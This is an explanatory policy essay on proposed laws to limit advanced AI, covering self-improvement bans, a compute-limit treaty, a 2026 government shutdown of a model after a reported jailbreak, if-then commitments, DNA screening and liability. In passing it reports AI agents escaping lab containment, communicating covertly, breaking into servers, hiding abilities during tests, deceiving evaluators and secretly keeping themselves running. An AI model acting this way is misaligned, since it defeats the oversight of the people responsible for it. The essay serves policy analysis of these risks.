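Casar has since suggested a smaller law. In early November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). A few days later he told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican votes, according to Reason. Another Democrat, Representative Ro Khanna of California, had announced a similar plan in September. Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit AI that improves itself until the federal government has safeguards, and would make violations a crime. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) also describes the ban as temporary.

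A law like this would have little effect on someone who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday. It could have a large effect on coding agents, because the agent that writes a hospital's booking system can also write the code that trains the next AI model. Schlangen notes that the September bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it, so a skinny bill would have to define it, and at least three definitions are available.

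Lawmakers could ban the ability to speed up AI research. The bill would then resemble a ban on the first precursor trait, and any coding agent with that ability would be illegal for everyone, including hospitals.

They could instead let coding agents stay on sale but ban developers from using them to build more capable AI. This would restrict the dangerous use and spare nearly all customers. The ban would need a lower limit, because a biologist who asks an agent for a program that trains a small image classifier is also using AI to build AI. It might sensibly apply only to work on frontier models. Enforcing it would then require inspectors inside the laboratories, since code looks the same whether a person or a machine wrote it.

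Or they could ban self-improvement that no human oversees. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has said that the industry must avoid this, and OpenAI's Chris Lehane has written that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening yet. This ban would therefore restrict no current product and perhaps no current practice, so of the three it comes closest to a rule that affects only future AI. But it might achieve very little. The acceleration that METR measured happened while people were still directing the research, and a company could satisfy a weak version of the rule by having one engineer approve whatever the agents proposed.

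Casar told the podcast that the restriction should last "until we have better control on the situation", which fits the second definition best. When the interviewer asked how a ban would work, he pointed to the September bill, which bans the ability. A skinny bill that copied its wording would restrict coding agents as much as the original.

### A treaty that limits training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded and Nate Soares leads, took a different approach in a draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The draft would halt progress towards superintelligence while preserving access to "current, safe AI applications". Governments would limit the computation used to train models, whatever the resulting models could do, so the draft mostly avoids the question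 of what counts as superintelligence.

The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under monitoring. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training. These limits are very low by current standards. The table compares the main limit with estimates for several models, though most of the estimates are uncertain. The figure for Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, comes from a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each piece of text in the training data. The model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion pieces of text.

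| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.3 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 7 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4 models (2025) | 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 75 |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 300 |

Under the treaty, a company could keep offering a model that it would be forbidden to train again. If it lost the weights of Claude Fable 5, it could not legally replace them. A new competitor could not train anything comparable, and the existing models would slowly go out of date. Their owners could give them web access and up to 10²³ FLOP of further training, but that is only about 0.03% of the estimated compute used to train Fable 5. People could keep the AI software they have, but it would improve much less than they might expect.

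To enforce the limits, governments would register AI chips and concentrate them in monitored facilities. The draft applies this to any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. This threshold makes sense given the training limits. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, though they could reach 10²² in under three weeks.

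The treaty would leave most downloaded copies of open-weight models outside its chip rules, partly because no inspector could find them all. This would benefit people who run these models on their own machines. Even a very large open-weight model can just fit on hardware below the monitoring threshold. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte, and sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory between them. Smaller models need a single chip.

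A hosted chatbot with millions of users needs far more than 16 chips, so the company would have to run it under inspection. Inspectors would have to confirm that the chips were being used to answer customers and not to train a new model. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because much of it consists of running a model repeatedly to generate attempts at a problem, which can look a lot like ordinary use from outside. If inspectors couldn't tell the two apart, a cautious government might cap the number of chips a chatbot could use, which would noticeably affect the service.

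MIRI's draft also prohibits some research, including work on more efficient training methods. Without that prohibition, the compute limits would weaken every year, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. A programmer could keep using a coding agent, but not to look for a better way to train language models. Because this rule restricts what people may do rather than the product itself, it affects software less than the American precursor clause does. It affects scientists more, and some would have to abandon their field.

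### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, introduced the UK bill as a private member's bill, without government backing. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that such bills very rarely become law. The campaign group ControlAI wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, and its *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents a domestic ban as the first step towards an international agreement.

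It defines a superintelligence as a system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". Most of these verbs describe something far beyond current products, but "circumvent" is weaker. A group of agents that evaded the police for a week while attacking hospitals would have circumvented a human authority, and might well have damaged national security, even if persistence were their only superhuman ability. Some existing models, running without their safeguards, may not be very far from being able to do this.

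Like the American bill, the British bill has a main definition that would spare ordinary chatbots, and the risk to them comes from a further provision. The bill would provide for monitoring and restricting the precursors to superintelligence, with new criminal offences to support the ban. If a precursor were only monitored, a developer could report that its coding agent had become better at AI research and continue to sell it, whereas a prohibition would remove the agent from sale. The British approach could therefore be much milder than the American one if officials monitored precursors first and prohibited them only in the most serious cases.

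### The drafting dilemma

All these proposals face the difficulty of writing a ban that officials can enforce in advance but that doesn't cover existing models. If legislators define superintelligence by outcome, such as the ability to disempower humanity or defeat the authorities, existing products stay legal. But nobody can enforce that ban in advance, because the only conclusive proof that a system can do these things is that it has done them. If legislators instead ban the abilities that lead to superintelligence, officials can test for those before a disaster, but the abilities develop gradually, and today's models already have many of them to some degree.

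A measured limit on a precursor can solve the problem under certain conditions. Suppose that existing models score *p* on a test of some ability, that the danger begins at a score of *d*, and that the largest jump from one model to the next is *s*. Legislators want a limit, *c*. To spare existing models, *c* has to be higher than *p*. To prevent the danger, it has to be lower than *d* − *s*, because a developer whose model is just under the limit might overshoot by a full jump when it trains the next one. A workable limit exists only if

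*p* < *c* < *d* − *s*.

AISI's simulated attack on a company network illustrates how the size of the jumps between models affects where a limit could be set, although the network was deliberately vulnerable. The attack has 32 steps, and Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, six more than the next best model. If the danger began at an average of 32 and the next jump were also six, a limit of 24 or 25 would spare Mythos Preview and still stop its successors in time. If the next jump were ten, no limit would do both. Setting a limit is harder for most precursors because nobody knows where the danger begins. The American bill attaches no scores to its traits, so any capacity to deceive humans counts, including a chatbot's ability to bluff at poker.

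Legislators could exempt every model in use before a certain date. That would protect current products, including any that turn out to be dangerous, and legislators would still have to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. The MIRI treaty avoids this dilemma by regulating training. An inspector can enforce a limit on training before anyone knows what the model will be able to do, and the limit doesn't make existing models illegal. But it also forbids many harmless models, including any replacement for the chatbots people already use.

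### The ban on blinding lasers

Governments have banned at least one weapon before it was widely used. In October 1995 they adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, on blinding laser weapons, and it came into force in July 1998. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and many of those devices could injure an eye. The negotiators wanted to stop the new weapons without taking away the existing equipment, which is close to what supporters of a future-only rule want for AI.

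The protocol on blinding laser weapons defines the weapon by its purpose. It prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye, or an eye with ordinary glasses, even if that is only one of their combat functions. It also bans transferring them, but not researching or possessing them. It exempts blindness caused as a side effect of legitimate military uses of lasers, including attacks on optical equipment. The blindness must be seriously disabling, which the protocol defines as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes.

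The ban on blinding laser weapons spared existing technology because it defined the weapons by their purpose. Engineers who design a laser to blind people make choices that other engineers can recognise, and an army that gives up the weapon can still use its laser rangefinders. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, can gain the ability to hack by learning to write good code, without anyone designing it to hack. A purpose test would exempt almost every model now in use, but it would also exempt a future superintelligence whose developer sincerely meant it to cure diseases. A ban on use alone would come too late to prevent a loss of control inside a laboratory. A few violations of the laser ban would be terrible for the victims but would leave governments able to respond, which might not be true after a loss of control over a superintelligence.

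The protocol also affected lasers that already existed. It has no exemption for earlier weapons such as the ZM-87, a blinding weapon that a Chinese company was already offering for sale in 1995. Armies could keep other lasers, such as rangefinders, but the protocol newly required states to take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people with them, including by training their soldiers.

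## Whether rules can wait until a dangerous system appears

Part of Premise 3 is that governments can wait until a dangerous system exists, or nearly exists, and still act before it causes a catastrophe. If they can, nobody needs to write rules for AI yet, and current software doesn't have to be restricted. The dispute over SB 1047, the bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, produced a detailed defence of waiting, which events in 2026 then tested.

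### Dean Ball's case against SB 1047

SB 1047 was close to a rule for future models only. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and no publicly available model fell under it at the time. An earlier version required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not contribute to large-scale harm, according to the Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, which favoured the bill, OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it, Elon Musk's xAI supported it, and Anthropic came to support it after the bill's backers took its suggestions into account.

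Dean Ball, who later proposed regulating companies instead of models, thought California's SB 1047 was premature. In *The Timing of AI Regulation*, a 2024 essay for his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he argued that if legislators waited for evidence of danger, they could write a law that fit the actual risk. The evidence would probably also push the federal government to act, which he thought was better suited to the job than California. He also worried about setting a precedent for regulating new technologies based on speculation.

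Supporters of the bill replied that by the time the evidence arrived it would be too late. Ball answered that this makes sense only to someone who holds three beliefs at once:

1. Models will leap from doing little harm to being able to cause a catastrophe, which SB 1047 put at roughly $500 million in damage.
2. Those models will be uncontrolled. Their developers might publish the weights from the start, or keep the weights private but control the models badly. Other companies might quickly publish open-weight equivalents, or a malicious group might build its own.
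3. Policymakers will stay indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first belief the most plausible because the damage from a cyberattack depends more on the value of the target than on the skill of the attacker, so a modest gain in ability could do great harm. He doubted the second because companies that keep their weights private can watch for misuse and cut customers off, and because only a reckless company would publish a model after a rival had shown that such models were dangerous. He rejected the third outright because the federal government had taken control of much of daily life within weeks during the pandemic, and "when it feels threatened, it tends to lash out aggressively".

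The third belief is stronger than Ball's opponents need. A government can be alarmed and still act too slowly, or act quickly and badly.

### How the three beliefs fared

AI models improved very quickly on AISI's hacking tests in the year before Claude Mythos Preview, but they did not jump suddenly from harmless to dangerous. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of Epoch AI's trend for exploiting software flaws, so anyone following the trend had some warning.

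On control, Ball was right that frontier models would stay closed, and no malicious group is known to have trained one. But he was too confident about the companies. He had asked whether they would notice customers misusing a product, but MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the worst failures of 2026 happened in the companies' own research and testing, where monitoring customers could not have prevented them. LawAI lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI as having announced, within a few weeks of one another, serious failures to contain AI agents. All four regained control, so the failures support a weaker claim than Ball's second belief.

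Ball expected Meta and the French company Mistral to be cautious about publishing dangerous models, but the leading open-weight developers are now Chinese. Neo Research, an AI safety group in Asia, judged DeepSeek's v4 Pro to be roughly three to six months behind the Western frontier in both general ability and cybersecurity risk, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

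Ball was right that governments would not be indifferent. California passed SB 53 within about a year of the veto, months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The federal government intervened about nine weeks after the announcement. But by December, Congress had still not responded to the evidence of danger with the carefully designed law he had hoped for, and the executive branch had acted alone.

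### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers could use the framework to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. Under one clause, the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ball still called the order a mistake that was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", Transformer reported.

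Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order barring every foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two most advanced models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access to both models for everyone. Fable 5 was by then available to hundreds of millions of people. Anthropic's older models stayed online.

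The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. By its account, the technique consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it, and other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that some people blamed the company for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications firm, while others saw the shutdown as an escalation of its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Because the government did not publish its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the shutdown prevented any harm.

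The order's legal basis was also doubtful. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet receives answers to questions, but never the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these export rules, and calls the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". A lawsuit challenging the order followed on 23 June.

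The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Fable 5 would now pass some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). A writer for the law firm Steptoe, who had already had trouble getting the model to answer ordinary questions about drug patents, found it "even touchier than before", though that is one user's impression.

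The shutdown also changed what other companies did. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. In early August, the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that a company that has seen a competitor lose its main product cannot treat a government request as optional.

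The episode confirms that governments can act fast, but it also shows that having no rules did not protect current AI software. A government without a prepared procedure took a product off the market for everyone, including users unconnected to the suspected danger. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* supports government power over truly dangerous models but criticises this use of it as arbitrary, because officials had no formal test or agreed threshold. David Sacks objected to restricting America's most advanced models at all, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). This was one episode, involving an administration already in a dispute with the company, and another government might improvise more carefully.

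### What Ball says now

In *Leviathan Waking*, published four days after the shutdown, Ball (2026) compared the United States to a country that has no drug regulator, discovers that some patients have fallen ill, and bans a valuable medicine indefinitely. He thought policy had gone from implausibly lax to incomprehensibly strict within weeks. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval.

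By then Ball had a personal interest. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reported on 19 June that OpenAI had hired him to lead a new policy team, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was one of the models affected. But he had criticised the executive order before the government restricted either company's models, and his complaint about secret requirements doesn't depend on who employs him.

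Ball no longer thinks every rule should wait. After the veto of SB 1047, he told the Lawfare podcast that making companies' safety plans public was "just a good idea in general", and in 2025 he supported SB 53, partly because new reasoning models had impressed him. According to the James Madison Institute, he and Kevin Frazier proposed in 2026 that labs voluntarily give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release. He remains wary of stronger rules. He told 80,000 Hours he mainly fears that early regulation will lock society into a bad arrangement and so help cause the outcome it was meant to prevent.

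### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a compromise between regulating now and waiting. A company or government decides today what it will do if a specific danger appears. A complete commitment specifies the dangerous ability, the test that detects it, how often to run the test, and the safeguards required if the ability is found. It also specifies what happens if the safeguards aren't ready, usually halting training or delaying release.

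For example, if a model raises novices' success in a simulated bioweapons test by more than a set amount, the developer must protect its weights from theft and put safeguards in place to block dangerous requests before releasing it. If the model never meets that condition, the developer only has to test it. This arrangement can also appeal to people who disagree about the future, since sceptics expect that the condition will never be met.

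Leading developers have written commitments like this into their safety frameworks, and the safeguards have taken effect. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model crossed its threshold for weapons assistance. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity in 2026, it planned to limit the model's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first. In both cases the company restricted dangerous uses and still brought the product to market, roughly as supporters of if-then commitments had promised.

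The commitments have been weaker where they could have stopped a company altogether. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind, arguing that a pause would not help while other companies continued. That argument may be sound for a single company, but it also means that voluntary promises are least reliable when competition is intense, which is when a dangerous model is most likely to appear.

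Penalties could make the promises more reliable. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model of a race between two teams. A team that skips safety work moves *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* a disaster wipes out everything it has won. When the prize is large, two unsafe teams do better on average than two safe ones if (1 − *p*)*s* > 1. If skipping safety work makes teams 50% faster, this condition holds when the risk is below about 33%. But because each team also fears losing to a faster rival, the model predicts that teams will keep skipping safety work until the risk reaches 1 − 1/(3*s*), or about 78% for the same gain in speed.

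In this example, regulators are therefore needed only when the risk is between 33% and 78%, but they seldom know the risk in advance. Penalizing all unsafe work would also suppress useful risk-taking when the risk is below 33%. Han and colleagues found that it worked better to let teams choose whether to promise safety and to punish only those that broke the promise.

The percentages don't apply to catastrophic risk. In the model, the reckless team loses its own winnings in a disaster, whereas a real catastrophe would mostly hurt other people, so a tolerable risk would be far lower than 33%. The finding about enforcement is more useful. SB 53 already works partly this way, but it lets companies decide how much to promise. A legislature that wants a dependable if-then commitment would have to write both the condition and the response into law.

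### Releases that nobody can reverse

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because it controlled the computers that ran the model. If it had published the weights, the Commerce Department's letter could at most have discouraged further copying. Export law is also weaker against open-weight models. Harvard Law Review notes that the regulations make an exception for widely disseminated software, and the publisher of such a model could invoke it.

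Stealing a model's weights has the same effect as publishing them, and Ball's 2024 list left theft out. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) points out that a laboratory with secure weights can delay a release when it discovers a dangerous ability. The delay achieves much less if a foreign government has already copied the weights.

If open-weight models are three to six months behind closed ones, as Neo Research estimates, an ability that first appears in a closed model could be in a downloadable one within half a year. In 2026 the executive branch imposed export controls 66 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview and wrote its framework in about two months. California took a year to replace SB 1047 with a milder law. A government could therefore issue an emergency order in time, but probably could not pass a new statute.

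The government may also start late. Policy analyst Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer, observed that Anthropic had released Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it. However, the estimate of three to six months comes from one group's evaluation of one model, and an open-weight developer might withhold a model known to have a dangerous ability.

A rule on publishing model weights is the clearest case for legislating before a dangerous system exists. The rule could apply only to future models and give up little, because the law can't recall models that people have already downloaded. It would only need to stop developers from publishing a model that fails a specified test, but it has to be in force before anyone trains such a model.

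Bad rules can also be hard to undo. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They make a similar point about SB 1047's $100 million threshold. In January 2025, months after the legislature passed the bill, DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million, excluding earlier experiments and research. California would have needed a new law to correct the threshold. This is a reason to wait, and to let an agency update technical definitions. It is a weaker argument than the one about open weights, because a legislature can repeal a bad threshold, even if slowly.

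### Preparing powers before using them

Winter and Bullock propose "radical optionality", in which governments avoid heavy regulation for now but spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate later. They argue that governments need years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and draft lawful powers, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately. They warn that an unprepared government might regulate in a "hamfisted" way. Their essay appeared on 20 April, less than eight weeks before the Fable 5 shutdown.

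Most of the proposals concern information and staff, and would not restrict any AI system. Two prepare for later restrictions. Legislators could pass if-then rules that take effect only when a condition is met, and could let an agency keep the definition of a frontier model up to date.

Critics fear that officials with power over AI will sometimes use it for purposes other than safety. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any government power to block a release will become a political tool. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan because of this danger.

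These objections count heavily against open-ended discretion but less against a narrow power set out in law, because the administration blocked a model in June without one. The Center for American Progress suggests that Congress may need to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, provided they disclose their reasons and courts can review the decision. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* favours a lasting solution that would also bind later administrations, since a president can undo executive measures as easily as make them. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process it described as "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

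Under a law of this kind, officials in June would have had to name the test that Fable 5 failed and hear Anthropic's reply. They might have blocked only some cybersecurity tasks, which would have left almost all users unaffected. The procedure would take longer than sending a letter, and in a real emergency a few days could matter. Legislators could allow an immediate suspension that lapses within a week or two unless a court confirms it.

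A reserve power would leave current software unrestricted only until officials used it. Fable 5 had been on sale for just a few days when the government acted, but it was already a current product. If Congress exempted every model on the market, officials could not use the power against a danger that testers found after release.

### Saving a pause for later

The same reasoning applies to a pause in frontier development. A pause is expensive, and governments could probably sustain one only until a country withdrew or the public stopped supporting it. Some people therefore want to save it until just before the dangerous stage, when researchers could study systems very similar to the ones they fear. If laboratories had paused for six months in March 2023, as the Future of Life Institute's letter asked, their safety teams would have spent the time studying GPT-4. A pause in late 2026 would let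 them study agents that have broken into another company's servers.

Anthropic took a position close to this in June, arguing that the world needs a way to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. It thought recursive self-improvement might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for, though it wrote that "we are not there yet", according to Transformer. Such an option needs early work because governments can't verify a pause unless they know where the large clusters of AI chips are and what they are doing, and they would need to agree on inspections before the emergency.

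The harder problem is knowing when the dangerous stage is about to begin. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that anyone could enforce a pause on self-improvement without first defining it. Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, but people who expect one face the same problem. By June, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. If such help became dangerous one month, nothing obvious would distinguish that month from the one before.

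People inside the laboratories may miss the signs too. One of OpenAI's teams noticed forbidden communication between agents in May, but the company didn't grasp how serious the problem was until July. Models that can tell a test from real use may also hide the ability that is meant to trigger a pause. People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. Winter and Bullock give the example of experts who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because it was less prevalent than flu.

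The usual remedy is to set the trigger well below the dangerous level of ability. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months on some reliable measure, a trigger at half the dangerous level would give governments four months to respond, and one at an eighth would give them a year. If legislators need the full year, they have to act on models with only an eighth of the ability they fear, and some of those models may already be on sale.

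## Measures that put no limits on AI software

Premise 3 also requires that the chosen action be enough to prevent a catastrophe. People who want governments only to fund research, monitoring and defences have to show that these measures would be enough without restricting any model. Most of these measures act on something other than the software, such as the companies that sell DNA or the programmers who repair security flaws.

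### Public research and monitoring

Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, doubts that anyone will pause AI research, but he wants the government to study how AI could develop goals of its own. His bill, described in his office's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, would authorise federal research grants and create a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman consulted Nate Soares about the bill and speaks of spending "a few million" dollars.

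Research of this kind prevents a catastrophe only if three things happen. Scientists must find a reliable sign of danger, such as a system copying itself to outside computers. Someone must then look for that sign in the right systems, including unreleased ones. Finally, the developer or the government must act on the result. Sherman's bill would pay for the science, but his description of it includes no requirement that a company let officials test a model or stop if a test goes badly.

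Some of its targets also seem better chosen than others. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had no known ambition of their own, so a test for ambition might have missed them. A test for self-replication looks more useful, because Ajeya Cotra expects the next serious incident to involve agents that secretly keep themselves running.

Another House bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, deals with access to the laboratories. George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it in August 2026. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, CAISI would track how well AI systems carry out AI research by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask companies for internal figures that they could not get by testing a product on sale, including estimates of how much work AI completes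 without human review.

Harrigan promised to track progress "without putting new mandates on American companies", as Capitol Releases quotes him. The bill relies on testing agreements between companies and the government, so a company that disliked the questions could presumably refuse to sign one. To get answers from an unwilling company, the government needs a penalty, and monitoring can then become a restriction. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would impose such a restriction by barring developers from deploying their systems until they disclose information about them.

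### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who wants to build a virus from its genetic code needs the genetic material, which is usually easiest to buy. Companies make DNA and RNA to order, and laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make it. Companies that screen orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and can refuse or report suspicious orders. Screening works equally well whether the customer learned the method from a chatbot or a textbook.

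California made screening compulsory with AB 1864, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), anyone who makes or sells the relevant sequences in the state must follow a federal screening framework from September 2024 and publicly attest to doing so. Manufacturers of benchtop machines must do the same. The law turns everything the framework says companies "should" do into a requirement. Violations can cost up to $5,000 a day, and only the attorney general can sue. The law places no duties on customers, such as drug companies, or on AI developers.

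The law reduces the risk that an AI system will help a novice make a weapon, because advice is of little use without materials. But a supplier outside California can still sell unscreened DNA to a customer in another state, and screening for known threats may miss a new design that works the same way. The law also ties suppliers to the 2024 version of the framework, so they don't have to follow later federal improvements until the legislature adopts them. It delays the provisions due to start in October 2026 by a year. Lehane, who endorsed AB 1864 on OpenAI's behalf as a "physical safeguard", wrote that it and the other California bills he supported could not replace federal regulation.

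### Repairing software with AI's help

Repairing software flaws faster protects against cyberattacks, roughly as screening protects against biological weapons. A model searches a program for flaws, and a person checks whether each one is real and how serious it is. The program's maintainers then write a fix, but attackers can exploit the flaw until users install it.

Project Glasswing greatly sped up the search for software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within a month. Anthropic also searched over 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, but repairs to those projects were far behind the discoveries.

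| Stage in open-source software | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Confirmed after human review of 1,752 of these | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | about 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The maintainers had fixed about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected more fixes soon, since many reports were recent and maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But it admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that repaired their own code did much better, using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

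Outsiders have had trouble checking these figures. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the data "fishy" and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, since publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. After five months of results, however, the security company VulnCheck still found many discrepancies in Anthropic's public list, though it agreed that AI tools find real flaws. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, Anthropic promises to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes installed.

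Faster repair also does little against an attacker who deceives people, as Mythos 5 tried to do in AISI's test. A maintainer with hundreds of unread reports is probably easier to fool.

Glasswing also depended on a restriction, because defenders had a head start only while Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale. Anthropic did this voluntarily, but a government that wanted to guarantee a head start for every dangerous model would have to require the delay by law.

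### Making developers pay for near-misses

Liability lets a developer release what it likes but makes it pay for the harm. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main tool of AI policy, because a developer earns the profits from a risky model while strangers bear much of the risk. A developer that expects to pay for the damage has a reason to buy every safety measure that costs less than the harm it prevents. Liability also gives it a reason to invent new measures, which a fixed list of rules seldom does.

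American law currently makes this difficult. A victim normally has to prove negligence, which means naming a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, and courts don't count "not building the system" as such a precaution, according to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. Strict liability removes the need to prove negligence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would apply it to catastrophic harm from frontier models. In its summary of the bill (2026), the institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few companies' laboratories.

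Strict liability alone does not solve the problem of size. A company cannot pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, and after a large enough disaster there may be no court to order payment. Weil would therefore punish near-misses, smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and tricks people into taking part. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

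0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion,

so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The award depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. At 0.02% the punitive damages would fall to $200 million, and at 2% they would rise to $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on an estimate like this, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. The example also assumes that the failure is discovered. If there had been only a one-in-ten chance of a visible accident, the company would have expected to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. A court could multiply the award by ten to correct for this, but then the company might be unable to pay.

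The economist Robin Hanson proposed a formula that spares juries from estimating the odds of a catastrophe. In *Foom Liability*, named after a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself and escapes control, he sets the damages at

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ.

*H* is the harm to the victims. *M* is a fixed sum above zero, which ensures that even a nearly harmless incident costs something. *F* is a multiplier greater than one, and *N* is how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

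- the system was improving itself;
- it acted as an agent;
- it could perform a wide range of tasks;
- it deceived people intentionally;
- its owner monitored it negligently;
- its values had changed greatly;
- it fought its owner for control of itself;
- it stole other people's property.

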